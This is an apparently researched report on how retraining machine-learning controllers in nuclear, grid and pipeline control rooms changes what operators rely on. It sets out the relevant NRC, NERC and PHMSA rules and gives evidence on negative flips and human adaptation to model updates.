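Grading by risk makes sense for retraining, because testing a crew on every update would waste effort on updates that hardly matter. It would suit the feedwater plant if someone recognised that the crew's action had changed. The written description does not show the change, because "take over feedwater control" describes the crew's job with both versions and only the time available differs. The reviewers would also never see version two if the company had already screened it out.

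### Proposed rule changes in 2026

The NRC is rewriting its regulations under an executive order of May 2025. Its July proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (NRC, 2026), would reform the rules for almost every stage of a plant's life and make two changes to 10 CFR 50.59.

One would let companies use risk calculations to answer the questions about how often accidents happen and how likely equipment is to malfunction. For existing reactors, companies would calculate how much the change adds to the estimated frequencies of reactor core damage and of a large early release of radioactive material. The risk model would have to cover the change fully, and the NRC would have to have accepted it for an earlier application. The plant would also have to maintain its safety margins and layers of protection. The other six questions would stay, and companies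 could still use engineering judgement instead of the calculation.

A risk calculation for a retrained controller would be correct only if it used up-to-date figures for the crew. In the invented grid example, the crew caught 90% of the January controller's mistakes. An analyst who updated the number of mistakes for July but kept the 90% would predict that one mistake per 1,000 disturbances would take effect, down from two in January. The true figure was seven. The proposed requirement that the model fully cover the change should prevent this error, but only if reviewers count the crew's ability to catch the new mistakes as part of the change.

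The other proposal covers safety analysis methods, such as computer models that predict how a reactor will respond to an accident. A company now usually needs approval to switch to a new method unless the NRC has already approved it for that use. Under the proposal, the NRC could approve the company's process for checking methods instead of evaluating each model, and the company could then use that process to change methods without further review. The NRC rejects a single generic process because reactor technologies and methods differ too much. The proposal does not cover controllers, although a regulator could approve a retraining process in a similar way.

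These changes were still proposals in late October. The first major reactor rule the NRC finalised under the executive order dealt instead with the use of test data from government reactor programmes (gHale, 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*). A separate proposal from September would make the licensing of control-room staff more flexible and reduce routine reporting and record-keeping (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). Some new plants may not use the existing criteria. PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide* describes an alternative for plants whose licences rely more on a risk model.

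If the NRC adopts the changes to 10 CFR 50.59, companies will make more of these decisions without prior review. Whether a retrained controller gets a crew test would then depend even more on how well the company compares the new version with the old one.

### Building up evidence in stages

Besides repeating a validation or relying on the old one, a company can collect evidence in stages. Boring and Lau argue that a single test at the end is less suitable for plants that modernise step by step. They also expect digital equipment to have a shorter useful life than the analogue equipment it replaces, so plants may have to modernise more often.

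They propose first studying how operators use the existing control room, then evaluating prototypes during the design, and finally comparing the finished system with the old one. Different stages can use different kinds of evidence. Operators can run scenarios in a simulator, specialists can check displays against human-factors standards, and experienced users can tell designers about the work. Early evidence can be less precise because it is meant to find problems while they are still cheap to fix.

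Plants already do some of this. The Limerick tests were a preliminary validation. Idaho National Laboratory had completed nine simulator studies of control room upgrades with licensed operators by the time Boring and Lau wrote in 2015. Early that year, the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency held an expert workshop on validating control rooms. Boring and Lau, who attended, report that a main theme was the need for reasonable confidence in both the design and the validation.

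A company with a retrained controller could continue the stages after installation by running a few crew trials with each new version. How much it would learn depends on whether it can combine the results. Suppose it tests eight crews with version one and two crews with each of the next five versions, and all 18 trials succeed. If the versions are alike in every way that matters to crews, and the trials are independent, the formula in the previous section gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 15%, compared with 31% from the first eight trials alone. If the versions differ in ways that matter to crews, only the two trials with version six count as evidence about it, and the bound is 78%.

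The company therefore cannot use the results to justify combining the trials. It first has to show that its versions make the same kinds of mistakes and leave crews about as much time to correct them. For the feedwater plant, engineers could check this in a simulator without a crew by inserting the same faults into both versions and timing how quickly the water level falls.

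## Which grid and pipeline controllers are retrained, and who checks the operators?

Nuclear companies have criteria for deciding whether crews need a new test after a plant change. Whether grids and pipelines need something similar depends partly on what their controllers do. Most of the machine learning that grid companies have described in detail makes forecasts, which people or conventional software then act on. Retraining a forecasting model can therefore change how a grid runs, even though the model sends no commands to equipment.

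Engineers have been considering wider uses for several years. In late 2022 and early 2023, a working group of CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, surveyed 109 participants in 26 countries, including 58 system operators, the organisations that run grids. CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* describes the five uses the group then studied: forecasting renewable power, checking whether the grid would stay stable after a fault, managing alarms, inspecting equipment from images, and relieving overloaded lines. The group chose them for the industry's interest as well as their maturity, so the list doesn't show how many were in service.

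Six system operators from Australia, North America and Europe compared their progress on AI in September 2024. ISON's *Artificial Intelligence in Power Systems* (2024), a short record of the meeting, reports that most of them were exploring machine learning for forecasting. Automated decision support for control rooms was still a research topic. The most detailed public accounts date from 2024 and 2025, and companies may have put more systems into service since.

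### Forecasts and reserves

ERCOT, which manages about 90% of the electric load in Texas, had two machine-learning forecasting tools in service by August 2025, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). One predicts how much charge the grid's batteries will hold, and the other predicts demand from large flexible loads, which are big customers that can change their consumption quickly. Staff use both tools to find and analyse problems in the electricity market.

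Every hour, the tools use new measurements to forecast the next two hours, the next day and the next week. The models are not retrained for these hourly updates.

The main forecast is the average of seven models' forecasts, which dampens the effect of retraining any one of them. If a new version of one model predicted 700 megawatts more demand than the old version, the average would rise by only 100 megawatts. But if engineers retrained all seven on the same new data, the forecasts might all move in the same direction, and averaging would do little to reduce the change.

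AEMO, the market operator in eastern Australia, gives a learned model more influence. Its Forecast Uncertainty Measure helps set the reserve, the spare capacity that can cover a sudden shortage. ISON reports that the model uses the weather, time of day, season and past data. The traditional method, N-2, holds enough reserve to cover the loss of two major pieces of equipment. The model's figure overrides N-2 when the model estimates greater uncertainty.

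Suppose N-2 requires 1,400 megawatts of reserve on a stormy afternoon and the model estimates that 1,700 are needed, so the grid holds 1,700. If retraining lowers the model's estimate for the same conditions to 1,200, the requirement falls only to 1,400, because N-2 still applies and acts like a safety filter. Retraining can therefore remove 300 megawatts of reserve in this case, but no more.

The crew might still notice the difference. If operators had learned to treat a high reserve requirement as a sign of a difficult afternoon, they would no longer get that warning. The update would have changed information they relied on, even though the model doesn't operate anything and the crew has no controller to take over from.

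### Keeping a model up to date

Companies can also retrain too rarely. Staff at PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia, tested a learned forecast of net interchange, the power that flows between neighbouring grids. The model performed exceptionally well on some connections, and PJM planned to put it into service. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) explains that PJM dropped the model because the team consisted of volunteers with other jobs, and nobody had time to evaluate and maintain it.

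They also describe how hard it is to decide when a model needs retraining. During the first COVID-19 restrictions, from March to May 2020, PJM's weekday peak load fell by 10.4% on average. A change that sudden is easy to see, but when a model's accuracy declines gradually, engineers may struggle to tell when to retrain it or switch to a backup. Automatic alarms can help, but only if someone is available to respond.

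A company that retrains a model only when it notices a problem can't plan crew training around a regular schedule. It may leave the model alone for a year and then replace it in a hurry. The new version would probably differ more from the old one than a monthly update would, and crews would have less warning.

Who controls the timing of updates depends on how a company gets its AI. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) distinguish utilities that build their own tools from those that buy products with built-in AI in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory report. AI can also arrive in devices such as smart meters. Large utilities can test several tools and have more structured ways of managing risk, while small ones often lack the bargaining power to make a supplier adjust its product. A small utility might therefore find it hard to persuade a supplier to delay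 an update until its crews had practised with it.

### Advice and automatic action

Controllers that advise on switching could affect crews more directly. When a transmission line is close to overload, operators can change the output of generators or switch equipment so that power takes a different route. A large grid has far more possible switching combinations than a person can check, so software could help. Participants in the ISON meeting listed this kind of optimisation as a possible research area. At least one advisory system, the GridOptions tool mentioned earlier, has gone beyond a research proposal, as an early AI decision aid in a control room.

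PJM has studied more drastic advice, on disconnecting customers. During a severe windstorm in 2022, it ordered a utility to disconnect some customers in advance because one more failure could have caused cascading outages. PJM's tools suit the usual case of one possible failure and one overloaded element. During the storm, 16 transmission lines or other elements were already out, and operators had to consider ten possible failures and several limits at once. Researchers developed a method that calculates how much load to disconnect and uses machine learning to suggest which local circuits to choose.

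The method passed its tests, but Walter and colleagues report that if PJM adopted it, an operator would still have to verify each plan before sending it out. That check would be demanding in a storm like this one, because the operator would have to judge, under time pressure, the software's answer to a problem too complicated for the usual tools. An operator who had practised with one version might know which of its suggestions to question, but retraining could change which suggestions need questioning.

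Evidence about learned voltage controllers comes mostly from simulated networks, such as the small test network that Thayer and Overbye used. Those experiments show how a controller behaves but not how a grid company would schedule or approve its updates.

Emergency control is harder to supervise because some actions, such as disconnecting load to stop a voltage collapse, may have to happen within seconds. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's HADREC project applies reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, to real-time emergency control. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) lists HADREC among the laboratory's technologies.

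A crew couldn't approve each action of a controller that works this fast, but it could decide beforehand whether to switch the controller on and deal with the results afterwards. A useful crew test would therefore examine whether operators recognise when they should disable the controller, and whether they can restore the grid after the controller acts wrongly. Retraining the controller could change the answer to both questions.

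Cassiadoro and colleagues write that control room staff have traditionally hesitated to accept new tools and automation. They say that to win acceptance a tool must, among other things, be accurate, be available around the clock and let operators take manual control when it malfunctions. But crews need more than a working manual override, because after an update they may no longer know when to use it.

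### Language-model assistants

Language models are entering the power industry mainly as assistants. PJM tested a chatbot that finds passages in its manuals and market rules. Dairyland Power, a US electricity cooperative, launched an assistant called VoltWrite and offers it to other cooperatives. Stewart and colleagues describe field inspectors using it through augmented-reality glasses. Neither assistant operates a grid, but a wrong answer about a procedure could mislead a grid operator.

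eGridGPT would be closer to the crew's work. The National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government laboratory, is developing it to help control room operators interpret data and choose actions. It combines a language model with a digital twin, a simulation that follows the real grid. The intended uses in Kroposki (2025), in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, include making sense of 1,000 alarms an hour and running 1,000 outage scenarios in half an hour.

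A related alarm tool gives the operator yes-or-no prompts. In one example, the first prompt is to rerun a power-flow calculation and the next is to change generator output. An unnecessary calculation does little harm, but changing generator output alters the grid. Since both need only a "yes", a habit of approving calculations could carry over to generator changes.

Security rules may slow changes to these assistants. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grids. Kroposki says NERC's cybersecurity standards currently allow no cloud services for this work, so the laboratory wants eGridGPT to run on a grid company's own computers. ERCOT describes the limit more cautiously, as a difficulty that might require NERC to revise some definitions.

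The restriction also happens to help crews. A model on a company's own computers normally changes only when the company installs a new one, so the company could wait until crews had practised with it, whereas a supplier can replace a cloud model itself. Small utilities get less of this protection. Stewart and colleagues note that many have adopted cloud technology quickly because regulators watch them less closely.

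The table lists the grid systems with the clearest public descriptions. None of those descriptions gives a retraining interval or names the person who approves a new version.

| System | Role | Status when described | Detail that bears on updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT's battery and flexible-load forecasts | Inform staff | In service, August 2025 | Forecasts refresh hourly. ERCOT says models need continuous tuning. |
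| AEMO's Forecast Uncertainty Measure | Helps set reserves | In service, September 2024 | N-2 limits how far an update could lower reserves. |
| PJM's interchange forecast | Would have informed staff | Dropped by 2024 | PJM had no dedicated staff to maintain it. |
| PJM's method for disconnecting load | Would propose a plan | Tested, not adopted, 2024 | An operator would check each plan. |
| eGridGPT | Would advise crews | In development, December 2025 | The laboratory wants it to run on the grid company's own computers. |

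The monthly retraining schedule in the invented voltage-control case is therefore an assumption about what companies may do, not documented practice. Hertel and colleagues found that monthly retraining improved load forecasts, which gives companies a reason to do it. But PJM's experience suggests that some will struggle to maintain a model at all.

### Leak detection and pumping

There is much less public information about learned controllers on pipelines, and companies rarely say how often they retrain them. Two likely uses are finding leaks and choosing which pumps to run.

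Leak-detection software commonly compares the flow into a section of pipe with the flow out, allowing for changes in the amount stored in the section. It raises an alarm if the unexplained loss exceeds a threshold. Starting a pump can temporarily disturb the measurements and set off false alarms. A learned detector can estimate the normal difference for each situation and raise an alarm only when the loss is unusual.

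Retraining a detector like this can teach it to treat a leak as normal. In an invented example, the alarm sounds when the loss is 10 cubic metres an hour above normal. A slow leak of 4 cubic metres an hour begins, too small to trigger it. A month later, engineers retrain the detector on data that include the leak, and it learns that a loss of 4 is normal. The leak now has to reach 14 before the alarm sounds. If it keeps growing slowly and the engineers keep retraining, the alarm might never sound. The engineers would have to compare the retrained detector with the validated baseline to see how far "normal" had moved.

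Pump optimisation software selects the combination of pumps and speeds that delivers the required flow at the lowest cost while keeping pressures within limits. A new version might select a combination that the crew has seldom seen. The pressures along the line would then look unfamiliar even though nothing was wrong, and operators who tell a leak from a stopped pump partly by the pattern of pressures would have to learn new patterns.

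### The training standard for grid operators

NERC's standards cover operators' training as well as equipment. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved the training standard PER-005-2 in its June 2014 order, *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standard*. Canadian provinces can also adopt NERC's standards, and PER-005-2 became mandatory in British Columbia in stages from October 2016.

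NERC's *Operations Personnel Training* (PER-005-2) requires each grid company to list the real-time tasks its operators perform that affect the reliability of the high-voltage grid, and to design its training around this list. The company must verify at least once that each operator can perform every task assigned to them. If it adds or modifies a task, it has six months to verify that the operators can perform it. NERC gives the verification requirement a high risk rating and the other five requirements a medium one.

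The six-month deadline is the closest thing in the standard to re-validation. Whether a retrained controller triggers it depends on how the company has worded its task list. One task in the generic list that Cassiadoro and colleagues compiled is to monitor reactive resources and use them for voltage control. That describes the crew's job equally well with version one and version six of the invented voltage controller, so a company using that wording would have no modified task and the deadline would not apply.

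A company could write a more specific list. NERC's guidance says a task's performance standard should be measurable or observable, and suggests asking how quickly or accurately someone must do the task. Suppose one entry read "reverse a wrong action by the voltage controller within ten minutes". If retraining the controller cut the available time to three minutes, the company would have to change the entry and verify its operators again. The standard's requirements don't mention AI, so this is only one possible reading of them. The company would also have to discover that the time had fallen, which the engineers at the invented feedwater plant failed to do.

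Even on that reading, six months is too long for a controller that changes monthly. If the company installed version two in early February and modified the task the same day, it would have until early August to verify everyone, but it would replace version two in March. Operators could spend those six months supervising one new version after another before anyone checked them.

The delay could be much longer for a task that is missing from the list. A company must review its list once each calendar year, and NERC's table of violations counts the six months for verifying operators from the change to the list. Suppose a company reviews its list in January 2026 and installs a voltage controller in February. It could leave the next review until December 2027, add the task of supervising the controller then, and finish verifying operators in June 2028, about 28 months after installation. This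 is a worst case calculated from the deadlines, and a careful company would act much sooner.

For verification, NERC accepts a supervisor's check sheet with the operator's name, the date and the task, or the result of a learning assessment. Neither has to record which version of a controller the operator used, so an auditor could confirm that an operator had passed the voltage-control task in March but might be unable to tell whether the operator had used version two or version three.

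Companies responsible for the grid's most critical operating limits, which prevent instability and cascading outages, must also train operators for emergencies with a simulator or similar technology. The technology has to replicate "the operational behavior of the BES", NERC's abbreviation for the high-voltage grid. If an AI controller acts on the grid, the simulation should arguably include the version now in service. But the standard doesn't explicitly require this, and a company might reasonably believe that an accurate model of lines and generators is enough.

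Emergency training matters even more because operators get so little practice at the rarest tasks. Cassiadoro and colleagues point out that an operator may go a whole career without performing some of the most important tasks, yet must remain able to do them. Taking over from a reliable controller could become such a task. Operators would then learn about the controller's mistakes almost entirely from training, and a simulator that ran an old version would teach them that version's mistakes instead of the current one's.

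### The pipeline control room rules

The US Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) introduced its control room rules in December 2009 to deal with human factors (PHMSA, *Pipeline Safety*, 2009). 49 CFR 192.631 covers gas pipelines, and 49 CFR 195.446 covers pipelines that carry hazardous liquids such as oil. Both rules have the same ten headings, which PHMSA's *Control Room Management Remaining Items of Concern* lists. They apply where people run a pipeline through a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, the software that gathers readings from distant equipment and sends commands back.

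The eCFR's *Control room management*, the government's online text, gives the liquids rule as of 6 August 2026. When a company adds, expands or replaces a SCADA system, it must follow an industry standard for displays unless it can show that parts of the standard are impractical. It must also check displays against field equipment, point by point, after it adds or moves equipment or makes other safety-related changes to equipment or displays. This check would reveal, for example, a screen that shows a closed valve as open.

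A retrained pump controller would pass through this check untouched, because the screens still match the valves and pumps.

The rule's section on change management begins with a broader requirement that companies coordinate "changes that could affect control room operations" with control room staff. A retraining that alters which pumps run could affect those operations. The rule then requires companies to follow the change-management section of API RP 1168, an industry standard for pipeline control rooms, and to involve control room representatives in planning physical changes to the pipeline's equipment or configuration. New learned parameters aren't a physical change, so whether these steps cover a retraining depends largely on how a company applies the industry standard.

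The industry standards can change separately from the rule's wording. According to the law firm Beatty Wozniak (2026), PHMSA planned to update some of the standards cited in its pipeline regulations from 1 January 2027, unless it received adverse comments by 23 June 2026. A future edition of API RP 1168 could therefore be a practical place to specify when control rooms must be told about retraining, though it would bind companies only once PHMSA adopted it.

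Alarm management requirements come closer to addressing a leak detector that changes. At least once a month, companies must identify any safety-related points that have produced false alarms or had their alarms suppressed. Monthly checks would be frequent enough for a detector retrained every month, and they should soon reveal a version that raises many more false alarms. They would not reveal a version that had learned to ignore a leak, because it would produce fewer alarms.

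Companies must also verify the set points of safety-related alarms whenever they calibrate or change the associated instruments, and at least once a year. In the invented leak example, the set point would pass this check, because only the learned value of "normal" has changed.

Pipeline training must cover abnormal conditions that are likely to occur together or in sequence, and must use a computer simulator or tabletop exercise to teach operators to recognise them. Operators must also be able to review the procedures for a pipeline set-up that is used only occasionally before they use it. This could apply to a pump combination that a new controller version is about to introduce, if engineers tell the training staff in time. The company must review its training programme every calendar year, with no more than 15 months between reviews. The 15-month limit closes a gap in the grid standard,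 but a controller retrained monthly could still change 15 times between reviews.

Since January 2018, PHMSA has also required team exercises for control room operators and the other people they would work with in normal operation or an emergency. These exercises could reveal that a crew misunderstands its controller if they include a mistake that the installed version might make, but the rule does not require them to include one.

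### Testing operators instead of the design

Neither PER-005-2 nor the liquids pipeline rule requires a company to test crews with a new controller before it enters service. Grid companies can check their operators months afterwards. Pipeline companies must train people and coordinate certain changes with them, but they don't have to show that crews can take over from the controller in time.

The grid standard also differs from a nuclear validation because it requires a company to verify that each operator can do the job, whereas a validation tests whether the control room lets representative crews do it. Suppose that half of a grid company's operators fail to reverse version six's mistakes in time. Under PER-005-2, the company hasn't verified those operators' capability, and the obvious response is to train them more. In a nuclear validation, the same failures would count against the design,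 and the company would have to consider whether the alarm sounds too late or the controller acts too fast.

One advantage of the grid approach is that PER-005-2 requires a company to check every operator, whereas a nuclear validation uses a few crews to represent all the others. An operator who was on leave during a validation might never have faced the controller's mistakes. Under the grid standard, that person also has to pass, at least if the company has put the task on its list. But PER-005-2 checks operators one at a time, so it could miss failures of teamwork, such as two people each assuming that the other is watching the controller.

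Outside regulators see little of this before it happens. For PER-005-2, the authorities rely on audits, spot checks, complaints and companies' own reports, and they examine records of past training. PHMSA can ask for a pipeline company's procedures and inspect its records. Neither set of operator rules requires a company to seek approval for a new controller version. Stewart and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was no widespread regulation of AI in the electric sector, and they expected standards to lag behind its adoption. The EU's AI Act, however, places duties on some AI used in critical infrastructure.

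NERC has begun a project on another effect of AI, the demand from data centres and other computing facilities that connect to the grid as very large customers. Mali (2026) summarised the project for PJM in September in *Reliability Compliance Update*. This demand could give engineers a new reason to retrain grid controllers, but the project's stated purpose is to manage the load, not to check how crews supervise AI.

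Under PER-005-2, the transmission company in the invented case could pass an audit in July without having tested anyone on version six. If its task list included only general voltage control, a long-serving operator's verification could even date from before the company bought the controller.

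## What changes for operators when a controller is retrained?

Experiments with image classifiers, language models and simulated robots suggest that retraining a controller usually changes something its operators rely on. This matters because a company can retrain a controller without testing its operators again. A version that makes fewer errors overall usually makes some that its predecessor did not, and versions with equal scores can behave quite differently. How operators would cope is less certain, because researchers have mostly studied people without special training doing short tasks on a computer.

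### Fewer errors, but some new ones

Suppose engineers test the old and retrained versions of a grid controller on 1,000 simulated disturbances with known correct responses. The old version gets 900 right and the retrained version gets 940, so accuracy rises from 90% to 94%. Comparing the results case by case, the engineers find that retraining fixed 70 of the 100 old errors and introduced 30 new ones.

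| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "negative flip" for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Here the 30 negative flips make up half of the new version's errors. A crew that knew every weakness of the old version would be unprepared for those 30 errors.

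Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, introduced the idea that an update can be more or less compatible with what users learned from the old version. The compatibility score expresses this as the share of formerly correct cases that are still correct:

compatibility score = 870 / 900 = 96.7%

Researchers also report a negative flip rate, but they don't all calculate it the same way. Yan and colleagues divide the flips by all cases, which gives 30/1,000, or 3%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides them by the formerly correct cases, which gives 30/900, or 3.3%. The second rate equals 100% minus the compatibility score.

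Versions with the same accuracy can have different compatibility scores. A version that fixed 40 errors and introduced none would also be 94% accurate, and its compatibility score would be 100%. A version that fixed all 100 errors but introduced 60 new ones would have the same accuracy and a score of 93.3%.

The difference matters if crews are better at catching errors they know. In the earlier invented grid example, the crew caught 90% of the January controller's familiar errors and 30% of the July controller's unfamiliar ones. At those rates, 10 of the old version's 100 errors would take effect. After the update in the table, 24 would take effect, made up of 3 of the 30 remaining old errors and 21 of the 30 new ones. If the update had reached 94% without introducing any errors, only 6 would. To match the old version's 10, the crew would have to catch 23 of the 30 new errors. The catch rates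 are assumptions, and a real crew might do better.

### Why the errors move

Training a neural network usually starts from random parameters and adjusts them in many small steps. Yan and colleagues explain that different runs can end with very different parameters and make errors in different cases, even when their error rates are about the same. They compared two image classifiers that had the same design and training data but different random starting points. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If the differences split evenly, replacing one classifier with the other would introduce new errors (negative flips) on 5.2% of the images without improving accuracy.

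A new model can make new errors even when it is much more accurate overall. When Yan and colleagues replaced AlexNet, an early network, with the much more accurate ResNet-152, the new network got 3% of the images wrong that the old one had got right.

New errors, or negative flips, are nevertheless rarer than they would be if the two versions' errors were independent, because some cases are hard for any version. With independent errors, the 1,000-case example would have 0.9 × 0.06 × 1,000 = 54 negative flips. It has 30, or 56% of that number. When Yan and colleagues trained a smaller network twice on the same images, the share was about 30%, so the example may be pessimistic. At 30%, the new version would have about 16 new errors and 44 old ones. With the same assumed catch rates, about 16 errors in total would take effect, which is still more than the 10 before the update.

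Language models show the same pattern. Sheng and Lu studied successive releases from four families of openly available models. In five of their comparisons, average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points. On one set of programming problems, the old versions had solved between 43 and 125, and each new version failed on 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved, so every new version lost at least 8% of the old solutions. A company whose vendor replaces the language model behind a control room assistant should expect similar losses, though the rate will depend on the task.

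Software that warned operators about these cases would help. Sheng and Lu tested several possible warning signs, including the new model's confidence in its own answer. On one multiple-choice test, they first considered only questions the old model had answered correctly. Given one negative flip and one answer that had stayed correct, low confidence identified the flip 82% to 85% of the time. In service, however, nobody knows which answers the old model would have got right. Across all the questions, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, where guessing would give 50%. No other sign worked well across all the tasks and updates. The flips also weren't limited to cases on which the old model had been unsure, especially in programming, so operators couldn't reliably use the old model's uncertainty to foresee the new version's mistakes.

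### Controllers that learn by trial and error

Controllers trained by reinforcement learning can be even less stable. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) studied software trained to play Atari video games. A single training update changed the software's preferred action in about 10% of situations. The researchers had asked more than 50 specialists how many updates a change of that size would take, and the median answer was 1,000.

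Late in training, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of situations, even in games where the software had stopped improving. Most of these changes were between actions with different effects. The changes became much less frequent when the researchers replaced deep learning with a simpler linear method. They think the most likely cause is deep learning combined with highly variable updates. Adjusting a network on a small batch of examples can also change its response to situations outside that batch.

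These figures describe software that is still learning. One update can reverse another, so ten updates don't necessarily change every action. If a company freezes its controller before installing it, the churn stops, but the controller's behavior still depends partly on when training ended. With online learning, the churn could continue on the grid.

Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared finished controllers, which is closer to the choice a company faces. They trained ten controllers for each of 18 simulated movement tasks, changing only the random seed. The controllers scored well, but their behaviour differed greatly from run to run. When the task was to make a cheetah-like figure run, one controller began with a small hop, another began by walking, and a third made a medium hop and then a larger jump. The researchers warn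 that such differences make safety validation unreliable, because an apparent improvement may be due to chance.

A voltage controller could vary in the same way. Two controllers retrained on the same data might keep voltages within the band equally well, even if one relied on generators and the other on reactors. Data drift adds to this variation, but some of it would occur even if the grid hadn't changed.

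### Training new versions to resemble old ones

Engineers can reduce the number of new errors. Yan and colleagues added a penalty that pulls the new model's outputs towards the old model's, most strongly on training examples the old model got right. For a network retrained on the same images, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the error rate stayed between 30% and 31%. Giving more weight to formerly correct examples only lowered the flip rate to 5.7%. Averaging several networks for both the old and new versions worked best, at 1.7%, but used 187 million parameters instead of 12 million.

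Bansal and colleagues proposed a similar penalty for new errors after finding that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks. Engineers can adjust the penalty to trade some accuracy for compatibility. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners*, which summarises this work, reports that they could choose a more compatible update without significant loss of accuracy.

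Researchers are still working on the problem. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) proposes another training method. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) uses the negative flip rate to limit how many correct answers a model may lose when engineers teach it to decline unanswerable questions.

Hussing and colleagues make separate reinforcement learning runs more alike by controlling how randomly the software chooses its actions. Suppose two training runs disagree by at most Δ about the value of any action in a given situation. If the temperature, which sets the amount of randomness, is at least Δ/κ in both runs, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their action probabilities is at most 2κ. This divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Engineers choose κ, and a smaller value makes the runs more consistent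 but requires more randomness.

One run normally has no access to another's estimates, so the practical method uses the disagreement between two estimates within the same run and lowers the temperature as they converge. This reduced the divergence between finished controllers about a hundredfold, and with a well-chosen setting their performance didn't drop. The strictest setting lowered performance by about 5% with one learning algorithm and by more than 10% with another.

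The task stayed the same in all these runs, but a company usually retrains because its grid has changed. Penalizing the new version for departing from old answers could then do harm. Suppose a controller receives readings of load and voltage but not of how many home batteries are charging. The right action for a certain reading in January may be wrong for the same reading in July, and the penalty would push the new version toward the January action. Engineers therefore have to judge both versions against the current grid before counting which cases are still correct.

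### Same screens, different work

The compatibility score counts each response only as right or wrong. Crews also depend on the steps the controller takes to reach a result, and retraining can change those steps without changing any number in the table of 1,000 cases. The voltage controllers below are invented, except for the behaviour attributed to Thayer and Overbye's controller.

Retraining a controller can change the signs that tell operators when to intervene. With Thayer and Overbye's controller, an operator could treat repetition as a sign to take over. If a retrained version repeats a command to a slow transformer because the second attempt usually works, an operator who takes over at the first repetition will interrupt a correct response. The new version's real failures might begin with inaction, which operators have learned to read as a sign that nothing needs doing.

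Retraining can also make the crew's idea of normal operation outdated. Operators would get used to the two actions that Thayer and Overbye's controller chose when every line was in service. A new version that chose six different actions might control the voltages just as well and have a compatibility score of 100%. But for the first few weeks, many of its correct actions would look strange. Operators might spend time checking them or reverse some of them. They might also get used to strange actions and stop checking, which is more dangerous if they had relied on strangeness to spot mistakes.

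An update can also shorten the warning before a handover. Suppose the old version holds some reactors in reserve and lets the voltage drift upwards as demand falls. The crew sees the drift about ten minutes before the controller runs out of reactors and hands over control. The new version switches reactors in earlier and keeps the voltage almost flat. It does better in the engineers' test because the average voltage is closer to the target. But once it has used the last reactor, the voltage rises quickly, and the crew gets two minutes' warning. Another display showed the number of spare reactors under both versions, but the crew didn't need to watch it with the old one.

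The score also excludes the 30 cases that both versions get wrong. In some of these, retraining may have turned a slow mistake into a fast one, as in the invented feedwater example, but that change would not count as a negative flip.

Systems with identical screens can also behave differently from site to site. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, points out that copies of one system can diverge if each site updates its copy with local data. In his example, a doctor enters the same facts at two hospitals and gets two different diagnoses. A pipeline operator who covers a shift at another control centre could likewise find that the leak detector there responds differently to the same readings.

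### How people respond to an updated AI

Bansal and colleagues tested whether new errors introduced by an update harm the people who work with an AI. According to *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, the shorter account of the experiment, crowd workers worked with an AI adviser for 150 rounds and learned from experience where it tended to be wrong. At round 75, the researchers replaced the 80% accurate adviser with one that was 85% accurate. Some participants got a compatible update, while others got a version that made errors where the old one had been right. The researchers compared both groups with people whose AI did not change.

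Over 75 rounds, an 80% accurate adviser would make about 15 errors and an 85% accurate one about 11. The compatible update improved the joint performance of people and AI, but the incompatible one reduced it, even though the AI had become more accurate. Performance dropped after the change and later levelled off again as people learned the new pattern of errors.

This is the best direct evidence that retraining can harm supervision, because the experiment separated the AI's accuracy from where its errors occurred. Hatherley argues that high-stakes work could carry substantial safety risks just after an update and while people adjust to it, before performance recovers.

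People may not realise that an update has made a system worse. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had 280 people correct a software agent that moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. After each of five rounds of corrections, the system proposed an updated agent. One group received only a notice, and the update took effect automatically. The other three groups watched the old and new agents side by side and chose between them. One of these groups saw the agents on the grid its members had just used for corrections, another on a random grid, and the third on the grid where the two agents' scores differed most.

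The choice of board made a large difference when an update was harmful overall. People who had seen the board they had just corrected chose correctly 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance, while those who had seen the board with the largest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time. The researchers had told participants that updates could make the agent worse. Both groups found the demonstrations about equally satisfying, so asking them which was more helpful would not have revealed the problem.

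A grid company could easily make the same mistake. After retraining a controller because of an incident, it might replay that incident to show crews that the new version handles it correctly. The demonstration would be accurate, but it wouldn't show crews any errors the retraining had introduced. To choose a more useful demonstration, engineers would first have to find the situations in which the two versions differ most.

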